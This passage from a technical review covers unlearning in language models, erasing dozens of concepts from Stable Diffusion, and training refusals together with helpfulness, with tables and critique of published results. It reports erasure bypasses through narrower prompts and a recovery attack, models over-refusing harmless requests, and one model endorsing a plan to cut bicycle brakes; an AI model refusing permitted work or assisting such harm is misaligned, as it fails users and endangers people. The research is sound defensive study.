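The adjustable weights mattered most. Removing them lowered the final general-ability score from 0.45 to 0.34, while removing the separate parameters lowered it to 0.39. Without the adjustable weights, the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones also fell, from 0.33 to 0.23. An overlap of about 0.35 already counts as sufficient forgetting on this benchmark, so the model forgot more than it needed to, as the theory predicts.

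ALKN reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. When Llama-2-7B had to forget three Harry Potter books in turn, its score on retained text fell from 0.69 to 0.46 with ALKN and to zero with NPO plus a retain loss.

### Separating forgotten from retained representations

Another approach is to change how the model represents the forget data. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) supplements an existing unlearning method with a loss term that pushes the activations for forget passages away from those for retained passages. The term also pulls together two versions of the same forget passage, made by switching off different random parts of the activations.

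They tested this on four consecutive requests to remove news articles from Llama-2-7B, using the MUSE-News benchmark. Retained knowledge is an overlap score on questions about other articles. The forgetting score measures progress from the original model towards one trained without the articles to be removed, and its maximum is 1.

| After request | Retained, SimNPO | Retained, with separation | Forgetting, SimNPO | Forgetting, with separation |
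|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.423 | 0.556 | 0.839 |
| 2 | 0.406 | 0.405 | 0.807 | 0.766 |
| 3 | 0.414 | 0.441 | 0.801 | 0.713 |
| 4 | 0.298 | 0.410 | 1.000 | 0.604 |

Between the first and fourth requests, the model lost 37.1% of its retained knowledge with SimNPO alone, compared with 3.0% when separation was added. These percentages exclude the knowledge lost in the first request, which was greater with separation. Over the sequence, forgetting weakened with separation but became complete with SimNPO alone. The combined scores after four requests were close, at 0.489 with separation and 0.460 without.

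SimNPO's results fit either overshooting or accumulated damage, since a model that is losing its abilities also gets worse at recalling the articles it was meant to forget. The weakening with separation is harder to interpret. Later requests may conflict with earlier ones, or settings that suited the first request may not suit a model that earlier requests have already changed.

It is also unclear how reliably separation protects retained knowledge. When Tang and Khanna repeated the sequence with the separation term at 30% strength, retained knowledge fell to 0.103 after the third request and 0.061 after the fourth, far below SimNPO alone. If separation steadily reduced interference, these scores should have been between those for SimNPO alone and full-strength separation. With so few runs, some of the differences may also be due to chance.

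### How small the tested numbers are

The largest test here involves 200 single facts, all from one series of novels. The sequential tests stop at four or five requests, though each covers 25 facts, four authors or a batch of articles. A company could receive more erasure requests than that in a day.

Small tests can miss a sudden failure, like AlphaEdit's collapse on Llama-3-8B somewhere between 300 and 5,000 knowledge edits. Researchers working on image generators have tried longer lists of dozens of concepts.

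A better test for language models would add targets in random order, so that later ones are no harder on average, and use the same amount of text for each. It would also score every target after each addition and compare the targets' gradients. If the model regained knowledge of early targets as new ones were added, and the old and new targets' gradients opposed each other, conflict would be the likely cause. If all the targets stayed forgotten while general ability declined, the cause would be accumulated damage or overshooting.

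## Removing dozens of concepts from image generators

Image generators offer the clearest evidence of how removal scales, because concepts are easy to count and removal is easy to score. "Violin" is one target, whereas a language model may be able to infer a removed fact from many supporting ones. To test whether "violin" has been removed, researchers ask the edited model for photos of a violin and run an image classifier on them. The *residual accuracy* is the share of images in which the classifier still recognises the target. The same test on concepts that weren't targeted shows what the model has kept. Researchers have tested lists of 50 or 100 targets this way.

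### Editing the weights in one step

Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion, which gradually turns random noise into an image. A text encoder converts each word or word fragment of the prompt into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers in versions 1.4 and 1.5. *Cross-attention* layers pass this information to the image. Each layer multiplies the embedding by two matrices, producing a "key" and a "value". *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the key guides where in the image a concept appears, and the value supplies its visual details.

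An engineer can remove a concept by changing these matrices so that its embedding produces the output of a harmless replacement. The standard way to do this is UCE, from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023). Let $W_0$ be one of the original matrices, $c_i$ the embedding of target $i$, $r_i$ the embedding of its replacement, and $p_j$ the embedding of a concept to preserve. The new matrix $W$ minimises

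$$\sum_i \|Wc_i - W_0 r_i\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_j \|Wp_j - W_0 p_j\|^2 + \lambda_2 \|W - W_0\|^2 .$$

The first term redirects the targets, the second protects the preserved concepts, and the third limits the overall change. The objective is quadratic, so an engineer can find its minimum by setting the derivative to zero, without any training:

$$W = W_0 + \Big(\sum_i W_0 (r_i - c_i)\, c_i^\top\Big) M^{-1},$$

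$$M = \sum_i c_i c_i^\top + \lambda_1 \sum_j p_j p_j^\top + \lambda_2 I .$$

*Empty SPACE* (2026) points out that the third term also guarantees that $M$ has an inverse. UCE already handles its targets together, because $M$ combines all their embeddings before the engineer inverts it.

Similar embeddings interfere with each other in this solution. Suppose two concepts have embeddings of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8, and that $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.5$. The table shows how far each concept's output moves, as a share of the change required for a target.

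| Situation | First concept | Second concept |
|---|---|---|
| First is a target, second is unprotected | 67% | 53% |
| First is a target, second is protected | 53% | 25% |
| Both are targets and need the same change | 78% | 78% |
| Both are targets and need opposite changes | 29% | 29% |

Protecting a neighbouring concept halves the damage to it but also weakens the removal of the target. Removing one of two similar targets helps remove the other if both require the same change to the model, but opposite changes largely cancel out.

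Reducing $\lambda_2$ towards zero allows the solution to meet every requirement exactly, provided that the embeddings are linearly independent. But the edit must then be larger because it relies on the small differences between similar embeddings. If a protected neighbour has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the target, the update is 1.7 times as large as for the target alone. At 0.99, it is 7 times as large. A larger update does more damage to concepts that the engineer didn't list.

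Several later methods build on UCE. RECE repeats the edit, each time searching for an embedding that still produces the target and removing that too. HOSE and SPEED replace the weighted penalty with a null-space projection. *SPEED* (2025) notes that this null space shrinks as the engineer protects more concepts, which is the same rank limit that applies to language models. The method therefore drops concepts from the protected list if the edit would hardly affect them.

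MACE is closer to a per-target formulation. It trains a separate adapter for each concept, then fuses them into one set of weights by solving a similar least-squares problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) credits MACE with removing up to 100 concepts and another method, EMCID, with making more than 1,000 edits at once. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE can't be applied to autoregressive image generators, but UCE works with any model that has linear cross-attention matrices.

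### What a removal costs its neighbours

Projection gives a rough estimate of how much removing some concepts damages others. If an engineer projects $m$ random directions out of a 768-dimensional space, an unrelated embedding loses $m/768$ of its squared length on average, which is 0.13% for one target and 6.5% for 50. An embedding close to a target loses far more, because projecting out one direction removes a share of the squared length equal to the squared cosine between the embedding and that direction. An embedding with a cosine of 0.8 to a single target loses 64%.

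Damage can also build up in something that many targets have in common. Suppose that every celebrity's embedding has a cosine of 0.5 with "person", and that the rest of each embedding is perpendicular to "person" and to the rest of every other. If an engineer averages $m$ celebrities, the part along "person" keeps its length of 0.5, while the individual parts shrink to a combined length of $0.87/\sqrt{m}$. The average therefore points more and more towards "person". Projecting out all $m$ celebrities removes

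$$\frac{m}{m+3}$$

of the squared length of "person": 25% for one celebrity, 77% for ten and 91% for 30. A joint projection is exact for the targets, but it doesn't prevent this loss.

Experiments confirm that removing a concept does the most damage to closely related ones. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) wrote 5,056 prompts that combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, and applied six removal methods, including UCE, RECE and MACE. The original model produced the concepts that should have survived the removal about 92% of the time, but the edited models did so only 53–68% of the time, and did worst on the concepts closest to the target. Of the six methods, UCE preserved the most of these concepts.

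The same experiments show that testing with a single simple prompt overstates how much a method has removed. After a target such as "car" was removed, it and variants such as "red car" still appeared in 23–35% of images. When Saha and colleagues erased a broad concept such as "vehicle", narrower prompts such as "car" bypassed the removal more than 80% of the time in six categories. Erasing the narrower concepts one at a time removed the broad one more thoroughly than erasing them all at once. Removing topics one at a time was also usually more thorough in the four-topic experiment on language models.

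Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, try to spare neighbours by changing the direction they remove. A target's direction $t$ contains features that it shares with other concepts, such as the general look of a cartoon character. Their method, CARE, records the value outputs of $M$ retained concepts as the rows of a matrix $B$ and replaces $t$ with

$$d = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M} B^\top B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t .$$

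Directions that the retained concepts use heavily get less weight in $d$. For example, let $t = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, and suppose the retained concepts use only the first axis, with a mean square of 1. Then $d$ is about $(0.53, 1.2)$. Removing $d$ instead of $t$ reduces the squared length of a neighbour on the first axis by 16% rather than 64%, but it reduces the target's squared length by only 76% rather than 100%.

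Upman and colleagues observed the same trade-off when they removed the cartoon characters Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together. Compared with projecting out the raw directions, CARE changed every retained concept less and removed Snoopy more thoroughly, but it removed Mickey less thoroughly. Mickey's *CLIP score*, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 26.6 before removal to 22.6 with CARE and 19.9 with the raw directions. The difference persisted when they added SpongeBob as a third target.

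### How ScaPre works

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Many, Forget Right*, developed ScaPre for long lists of targets. It edits each cross-attention matrix in four steps.

1. **Find the targets' joint subspace.** ScaPre adds up the products $cc^\top$ for every word fragment in every target's name, which gives a matrix $S$. It also applies singular value decomposition to the targets' embeddings. From the axes $U$ and singular values $\sigma_i$, it builds $R = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\tilde\sigma)\,U^\top$ with $\tilde\sigma_i = \sigma_i/(1+e^{\sigma_i})$. The penalty $\mathrm{tr}(WAW^\top)$, with $A = \lambda I + S + R$, then discourages large weights along the targets' directions.

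2. **Find the relevant outputs.** For each output channel of the matrix, ScaPre records whether the channel is on or off for target prompts and for neutral prompts. It then calculates the *mutual information*, which measures how much the channel's state reveals about the type of prompt. With equal numbers of both types, a channel that is on for every target prompt and off for every neutral one scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and a channel that ignores the difference scores 0. ScaPre keeps each channel's highest score over all the targets and divides it by the highest score of any channel. The results, $\alpha_i$, form the diagonal of a matrix $B$.

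3. **Solve for the new weights.** If the columns of $C$ are the targets' embeddings and the columns of $V$ are the desired outputs, the new weights satisfy
$$BW + WA = VC^\top .$$
In the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of $A$, this only requires dividing each entry on the right by $\alpha_i + a_j$, where $a_j$ is an eigenvalue of $A$.

4. **Move back towards the original.** ScaPre compares $WW^\top$ with $W_0W_0^\top$, which describe how the layer's outputs vary together, and moves the new matrix part of the way towards the old one.

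The two subspace terms, $S$ and $R$, weight directions differently. Suppose 50 embeddings of length 1 each represent one word fragment, and every pair has a cosine of 0.5. On the axis they share, $S$ contributes a penalty of 25.5 and $R$ only 0.03. On each of the other 49 axes, $S$ contributes 0.5 and $R$ contributes 0.23. Deng and colleagues describe $R$ as a way to suppress directions where many targets overlap, but in this example it has almost no effect on the shared axis.

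The equation in step 3 can't be the whole method, because nothing in it ties $W$ to the original weights. An input perpendicular to all the target embeddings would produce an output of zero. Deng and colleagues often set $V$ to zero for complete forgetting, which makes $W = 0$ the only solution, and step 4 as published would leave it at zero. The edited models still produce good images, so the code used in the experiments must do something the paper omits.

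### Fifty objects at once

The main test removes from Stable Diffusion 50 kinds of object, including animals, vehicles, furniture and food. The table gives the average residual accuracy, then the CLIP score and FID for ordinary captions. ESD retrains the model to steer away from each target, and Sculpting Memory trains a changing selection of weights.

| Method | Residual accuracy | CLIP score | FID |
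|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.7% | 31.4 | 13.9 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 22.2 | 56.8 |
| RECE | 0.0% | 21.8 | 62.6 |
| ESD | 19.6% | 28.2 | 18.1 |
| Sculpting Memory | 22.5% | 28.8 | 14.9 |
| MACE | 78.9% | 31.2 | 17.7 |
| ScaPre | 3.9% | 29.4 | 17.2 |

UCE and RECE removed every target by breaking the generator. An earlier paper, *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), reported a similar collapse when UCE was used to correct 140 misunderstood names. MACE kept the quality high but removed very little. ScaPre was better than ESD on all three measures and edited the model in about two minutes.

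Deng and colleagues rank the methods by a combined score for removal and quality. They rescale each measure by its average and spread across the methods in the comparison, so adding or dropping one method changes the scores of the others. For example, Sculpting Memory scores 51.3 in one table and 57.8 in another, although its accuracy and CLIP score are the same in both. Two alternative formulas in the paper also depend on which methods are compared. The separate measures are more informative, and they still support ScaPre's advantage.

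The figures for MACE are more doubtful. MACE left a residual accuracy of 78.5% even when Deng and colleagues removed only ten objects, so the number of targets can't explain its failure. In the detailed results for 50 objects, its residual accuracy is exactly 1.0 percentage point below that of FMN, an unrelated method, for 41 of them. Separate sets of generated images would be very unlikely to produce such a regular gap. These baseline measurements should be repeated before they are used as evidence about MACE.

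ScaPre also removed some concepts less completely than its average suggests. The classifier still recognised 19.2% of dining tables and 17.5% of sports cars, but no bananas or burritos. An attack that uses the model's internal workings to recover erased concepts scored 60.9 against ScaPre and 93.2 against UCE, where a lower score means better resistance to the attack. ScaPre therefore makes erased concepts harder to recover than UCE does, but the model keeps much of its ability to generate them.

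### Look-alikes, and which parts of ScaPre help

In a second test, Deng and colleagues used five groups of similar concepts: dogs, cats, fruit, boats and balls. They removed two concepts from each group and tried to keep three. For example, they removed golden retrievers and tried to keep Chesapeake Bay retrievers.

| Method | Ten targets | Fifteen neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.9% | 86.6% |
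| UCE | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| RECE | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| ESD | 55.6% | 57.7% |
| MACE | 76.4% | 78.6% |
| ScaPre | 5.8% | 76.3% |

UCE destroyed the model's ability to generate the look-alikes long before the generator as a whole collapsed, since its CLIP score on ordinary captions was still 28.0. ESD weakened targets and look-alikes almost equally. Only ScaPre removed the targets while preserving the look-alikes, though not in every case. It reduced accuracy on ping-pong balls, which the model should have kept, from 94.2% to 60.8%.

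Deng and colleagues removed the components one at a time to find out which ones matter. The table gives accuracy on concepts that should remain, and the CLIP score with 50 targets.

| Version | Kept, 5 targets | Kept, 50 targets | CLIP score, 50 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ScaPre | 85.4% | 72.1% | 29.4 |
| Without $S$ | 83.8% | 63.9% | 28.6 |
| Without $R$ | 82.9% | 62.6% | 28.8 |
| Without the move towards the original | 83.2% | 60.4% | 28.4 |
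| Without the channel weights | 82.6% | 55.2% | 27.6 |

Every component matters more with 50 targets than with five. At 50 targets, the joint-subspace terms $S$ and $R$ each add 8 to 10 percentage points. The channel weights add the most, 17 points, and they depend on separate scores for each target rather than on the joint subspace.

The two subspace terms may matter more than these numbers show, because when one is removed, the other could partly make up for it. When Deng and colleagues removed both terms and the move towards the original, the generator broke, but that test doesn't show which of the three had prevented the collapse. Even the full method kept 13 points less with 50 targets than with five.

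### Grouping concepts under a shared category

In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Stable Diffusion became worse at drawing any person as they erased more celebrities with existing methods. Their method groups similar targets under a broader concept, or *supertype*, and protects the supertype. A clustering algorithm forms the groups, and a language model names them. Nine species, including the macaw and the bald eagle, come under "bird", and all the celebrities come under "person".

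Each group has one adapter, which changes a layer's output for an input $h$ from $Wh$ to

$$Wh + A_jB_jh .$$

The small matrix $B_j$ selects a few directions of the input, and $A_j$ determines how the output changes along them. In their design, SuPLoRA, Tu and colleagues choose a $B_j$ whose directions are perpendicular to the main directions of the supertype's embeddings, then freeze it and train only $A_j$. For an embedding $h$ of "bird" in the protected subspace, $B_jh = 0$, so the adapter has no effect on it however long training lasts.

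Training uses a technique from MACE to reduce the model's attention to the parts of an image that show a target, and applies the ordinary image training objective to the rest. A least-squares fit then merges all the adapters into the model's weights. The fit is a compromise between groups, so it weakens the exact protection of each supertype.

Tu and colleagues compared their method with MACE as they increased the number of concepts to remove. "Kept objects" is the accuracy on 100 objects that the model should still draw.

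| Targets | Kept objects, MACE | Kept objects, SuPLoRA | Erased objects, MACE | Erased objects, SuPLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 objects | 92.9% | 93.4% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| 10 objects, 10 celebrities | 81.3% | 87.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| 20 objects | 79.9% | 82.5% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| 20 objects, 20 celebrities | 59.1% | 73.9% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| 30 objects, 30 celebrities, 4 sexual terms | 50.6% | 65.0% | 9.2% | 4.2% |

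The targets stayed erased as the list grew, so there is little sign that removing one brought back another, but the rest of the model got worse. With MACE, adding ten celebrities to a removal list of ten objects lowered accuracy on the kept objects almost as much as adding ten more objects did. Similarity between the concepts can't easily explain that, so part of the damage seems to accumulate whatever the engineer removes. SuPLoRA reduced the damage, but accuracy on kept objects still fell by about a third from its original level of around 97%.

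These results also contradict Deng and colleagues' findings on the older methods. MACE left only 5% of ten objects here, compared with 78.5% in their test. UCE kept a CLIP score of 29.8 after removing all 64 concepts in the last row, whereas in their test it fell to 22.2 with 50 objects. The concepts, prompts and settings differ between the two experiments, so neither shows a fixed number of targets at which a method fails.

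The ablations separate the effect of grouping from the effect of the protected subspace. In the next table, each row removes one more component.

| Version | Kept concepts | CLIP score for supertypes | Adapter size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.9% | 26.21 | 7.1 MB |
| One adapter per concept | 72.5% | 25.98 | 28.5 MB |
| … and no protected supertypes | 67.8% | 25.19 | 28.5 MB |
| … and no ordinary image training | 60.5% | 24.99 | 28.5 MB |

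This is a rare direct comparison of merged and separate targets. Grouping cut the adapters to a quarter of the size but improved preservation by only 0.4 percentage points. Some groups contain a single object, such as "totem pole" under "monument", which limits what grouping could achieve. Protecting the supertypes added 4.7 points, and ordinary image training added 7.3.

The benefit of the protected subspace comes largely from freezing $B_j$, even at random values. An ordinary adapter scored 25.19 for supertypes. Freezing $B_j$ at random values raised the score to 26.08, and freezing it at SuPLoRA's chosen directions raised it only slightly more, to 26.21. When Tu and colleagues started with the chosen directions but allowed training to change them, the score fell to 25.22. The projection formula suggests that random values work because five random directions in a 768-dimensional space capture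 on average only $5/768$, or 0.65%, of the squared length of a supertype's embedding, so a random $B_j$ is already nearly perpendicular to it.

### One hundred celebrities, one after another

In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion one by one, replacing each with "person". They also tried to keep 100 other celebrities recognisable.

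Their analysis explains how small errors become large ones. A closed-form edit for a single target with a one-fragment name has the form $\Delta_i = a_ib_i^\top$. It changes the output for another prompt $x$ by $a_i(b_i \cdot x)$, so after $N$ edits the total change is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,(b_i \cdot x) .$$

If 100 edits each change the output by one unit, the total change has a length of 10 when the changes are perpendicular to each other and 100 when they all point the same way.

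Wu and colleagues identify two reasons for this build-up. First, every edit slightly disturbs the model's output for "person", and these disturbances add up in any prompt whose embedding has a component along "person". They also spoil earlier removals, because a prompt for an erased celebrity may now produce noise instead of an ordinary portrait. Second, successive edits often change the output in similar directions.

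Their method, CEASE, starts from SPEED's null-space edit and adds a constraint for each cause. It requires $\Delta_i r = 0$, where $r$ is the embedding of "person", so no edit can change the replacement. It also applies singular value decomposition to the sum of all past edits to find their main output directions. When past edits interfere with the current target, CEASE projects the new edit away from those directions.

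The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after all 100 removals. A vision-language model judged whether it could name the person in each image. FID here measures how far each model's images are from the original model's images for the same ordinary captions, so the original scores zero.

| Method | Erased celebrities named | Kept celebrities named | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
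| Original model | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.5 | 0 |
| ESD | 23.0% | 12.9% | 22.0 | 61.5 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.2 | 241.4 |
| RECE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.3 | 616.5 |
| Sculpting Memory | 1.0% | 0.3% | 25.3 | 47.5 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.1 | 107.2 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.2 | 46.2 |

After removals with Sculpting Memory, the model still generated everyday scenes well but had lost almost all the celebrities it was meant to keep, so a score on ordinary captions isn't enough. SPEED kept most of the celebrities on its protected list but damaged unrelated scenes, which the list didn't cover. CEASE came close to the original model on both celebrities and scenes, and its results varied little when Wu and colleagues changed the order of the removals.

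Most of the improvement came from protecting a single well-chosen embedding, the replacement. That constraint alone raised the share of kept celebrities from SPEED's 54.4% to 65.2% and lowered FID from 107.2 to 48.6. Projecting away from the subspace of all past edits, without the first constraint, kept 63.7% with an FID of 59.7. Adding this projection to the first constraint gained only another 0.7 points and lowered FID by 2.4. Wu and colleagues didn't remove the same 100 celebrities jointly with CEASE, so their results don't show whether one combined edit would have done less damage.

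Wu and colleagues also measured the accumulated change in the value outputs directly. UCE ended with slightly less change than CEASE on ordinary captions, although UCE's images were far worse. The measure excludes changes to the key matrices, and the researchers warn against using it alone to rank methods.

The advantage of CEASE also depends on the generator. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 date from 2022 and use the same type of text encoder, while version 2.1 uses a different one with 1,024-dimensional embeddings. On version 2.1, UCE didn't collapse and kept 68.2% of the other celebrities recognisable, but it left 47.0% of the erased ones recognisable too. SPEED was better than CEASE at both removing and keeping celebrities. It left 12.2% of the erased celebrities recognisable and kept 72.0% of the others, compared with 34.2% and 69.6% for CEASE. CEASE kept only a small lead on ordinary captions,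 with an FID of 38.2 against 41.9 for SPEED. Wu and colleagues leave newer generators such as FLUX to future work.

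## Training refusals together with other objectives

Developers usually train a model to refuse while also training it to be helpful. In supervised fine-tuning, they mix refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to harmless ones. In preference training, they use pairs of answers labeled to show which is better. In reinforcement learning, separate models score each answer for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In all three, training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones with similar wording. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about killing a person may also refuse questions about killing an opponent in a video game.

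### How refusal training spreads to harmless requests

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones that look dangerous. They then repeated the training with less weight on the harmful examples. The first results column averages five over-refusal tests, and GPT-5.1 judged the answers.

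| Weight on harmful examples | Harmless requests answered | Safe answers, JailbreakBench | Safe answers, four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 96% | 97.9% |
| 0.75 | 86.9% | 91% | 93.6% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 86% | 87.8% |

A stronger refusal signal made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Halving the signal's weight raised compliance by only two percentage points and lowered safety by ten, so weakening the signal is a poor way to reduce over-refusal.

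To explain the spread, the researchers compare two possible answers to a harmless request $x$, a refusal and a helpful reply. The *refusal margin* is

$$m = \ln p(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \ln p(\text{helpful reply} \mid x).$$

Let $g_{\text{ref}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ be the loss gradients for giving each answer, and let $\bar g$ be the average gradient of the harmful training examples. A step of size $\eta$ against $\bar g$ changes the margin by about

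$$\eta\,(g_{\text{ref}} - g_{\text{help}}) \cdot \bar g .$$

Suppose $g_{\text{help}} \cdot \bar g = 1$ and $g_{\text{ref}} \cdot \bar g = 3$. With a step size of 0.01, the log probability of the helpful reply rises by 0.01 and that of the refusal by 0.03. The model becomes more likely to refuse, even though the loss on the helpful reply has fallen. A developer who checked only for gradient conflict would miss this change because no dot product is negative.

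In three models, a condition that guarantees a first-order rise in the margin held for 70–84% of the harmless requests tested. The predicted changes correlated only weakly with the changes after a real step (rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.37), so this mechanism is probably one of several causes of over-refusal.

### Projecting out a refusal subspace

The same researchers' method, GOAL, changes how a model trains on harmless requests that look dangerous. It computes a gradient for each harmful example, applies singular value decomposition to these gradients, and keeps the ten leading directions as a *refusal subspace* with projection matrix $P$. During training, it replaces the gradient $g_{\text{help}}$ of each dangerous-looking harmless example with $g_{\text{help}} - Pg_{\text{help}}$. It leaves the gradients of harmful and ordinary examples unchanged.

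It may seem odd to discard part of a gradient that teaches the model to answer. The discarded part does make the helpful reply more likely, but it often makes a refusal more likely still. This happens when

$$Pg_{\text{ref}} \cdot Pg_{\text{help}} > \|Pg_{\text{help}}\|^2 ,$$

which was true for 70–76% of the harmless requests tested. For the others, the projection gives up progress that would have helped or made no difference.

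GOAL also adds a *contrastive loss*, which separates the final-layer activations for harmful requests from those for harmless requests that look dangerous. The next table compares GOAL with plain fine-tuning on the same data. Compliance is again the average over five tests, and safety is the share of safe answers to 516 harmful prompts.

| Model | Compliance: original | Fine-tuned | GOAL | Safety: original | Fine-tuned | GOAL |
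|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | 71.7% | 76.0% | 85.7% | 97.5% | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 61.9% | 85.5% | 90.9% | 99.8% | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 60.0% | 84.0% | 89.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

On the two Llama models, most of the improvement came from adding 100 correctly answered examples to the training data, which plain fine-tuning also used. GOAL added another five or six points. Unsafe answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat still rose from one to seven after GOAL, compared with eleven after plain fine-tuning. Three human raters who didn't know which method had produced each answer confirmed the ranking on 200 harmless prompts, counting refusals in 21.5% of answers after plain fine-tuning and 10% after GOAL.

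On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the projection alone raised compliance from 85.5% to 87.4%, and the contrastive loss alone raised it to 86.3%. Combining them raised compliance by more than the sum of their separate gains. PCGrad, which acts only when the dot product of two gradients is negative, reached 85.2%, no better than plain fine-tuning. Projecting against only the average harmful gradient gave 86.2%, so the extra directions seem to help.

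The subspace doesn't depend much on the source of the harmful prompts. When the researchers built it from either of two other datasets, GOAL's compliance stayed between 90% and 91% and its safety between 98% and 99%. They didn't try the leading directions of ordinary training examples. That would have been a useful control, because Ponkshe and colleagues found that the leading directions of safety updates also contribute to learning in general.

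For a developer with many refusal targets, the most interesting result is that ten axes captured 78% of the squared length of the gradients from 200 harmful examples. Part of this concentration arises because refusals tend to be worded alike. Pairing the same refusals with ordinary prompts gave 57%, and pairing ordinary prompts with helpful answers gave 29%. The harmful prompts therefore seem to add to the concentration themselves. But the researchers didn't sort the prompts by type of harm, so the gradients for a rare category could still lie mostly outside the ten axes.

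### When preferences disagree about the same answers

Preference training makes the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness explicit. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common method, starts from a pair of answers and a reference copy of the model. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, let

$$z = \ln\frac{p(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \ln\frac{p(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} .$$

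The loss is $-\ln\sigma(\beta z)$, where $\beta$ is a constant. It falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer more than the reference copy does.

If one answer is more helpful and the other more harmless, the second objective's loss on the same pair is $-\ln\sigma(-\beta z)$. The two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so no algorithm can improve both objectives on that pair. A weighted sum with weight $w$ on the first objective is minimized where $\sigma(\beta z) = w$. Both objectives can improve together only through pairs on which the labels agree, or by doing slightly worse on one pair to gain more on another.

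Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapt CAGrad to this setting. Their method, RACO, starts from the developer's weights $w_i$ and the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$. CAGrad's worst-case problem then supplies correction weights $p_i$, which tend to favour the objectives that $g_0$ neglects. RACO limits each correction weight to the developer's own weight and forms the update

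$$d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|}, \qquad \tilde G = \sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\, g_i .$$

The limit prevents the correction from favouring an objective that the developer considers minor. A small example in the paper has two prompts on which the objectives disagree completely, with 5% of the weight on the first objective and 95% on the second. The table shows the losses after 100 steps.

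| Method | First loss (5%) | Second loss (95%) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

RACO ends between CAGrad and the plain weighted sum on every measure. CAGrad's first step lowers both losses, whereas RACO's first step raises the first loss to 1.51 but lowers the second faster. Clipping therefore weakens CAGrad's protection of the neglected objective. If that objective were one of many harm categories, each with a small weight, the developer might want to keep the full protection.

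With full gradients, RACO keeps CAGrad's convergence guarantee for the weighted loss, so it converges to the same kind of point as training on a weighted sum. A second theorem, for two objectives, shows that clipping never weakens the guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss. Neither result implies that RACO finds a better trade-off than a weighted sum, so that claim depends on the paper's experiments.

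The experiments covered two objectives at a time. On the safety dataset BeaverTails, the researchers trained four models of about 4 billion parameters for helpfulness and harmlessness, using five weightings. They report that RACO gave a better trade-off curve than a weighted sum or AMoPO, a method that adapts the weights during training. In one example from models trained with 80% of the weight on helpfulness, a user planned to break someone's bicycle brakes. The AMoPO model replied "That sounds like a great plan!", while the RACO model told the user not to do it.

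GPT-5.1 also compared the methods' answers directly, with instructions to put harmlessness first. RACO won 47–71% of comparisons at equal weights and 53–77% with 80% of the weight on helpfulness. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/166, which suggests about 166 comparisons each. With that many, chance could move a result by about eight percentage points. By that standard, RACO was clearly ahead in eight of these 16 match-ups and roughly level in the rest. The researchers chose $c$ separately for different models, between 0.4 and 0.8, while the weighted sum doesn't have this constant to tune. The results are encouraging, but they don't overturn Xin and colleagues' finding that a well-tuned weighted sum is hard to beat.

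### Letting the majority overrule an objection

*Pareto-lenient consensus*, from Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, accepts temporary losses on one preference if the others gain enough. It works with reinforcement learning, where the *advantage* $A_k$ measures how much better a choice of word scored on preference $k$ than expected. For each preference, the method adds up the advantages of all the others:

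$$S_{-k} = \sum_{j \ne k} \frac{w_j}{\|w_{-k}\|}\, A_j ,$$

where $w_{-k}$ is the list of the other preferences' weights. If $A_k$ is negative and $S_{-k}$ is at least zero, the method multiplies $A_k$ by $2\sigma(-S_{-k}/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how quickly the objection loses force. Otherwise it leaves $A_k$ alone. Training then uses the weighted sum of the adjusted advantages.

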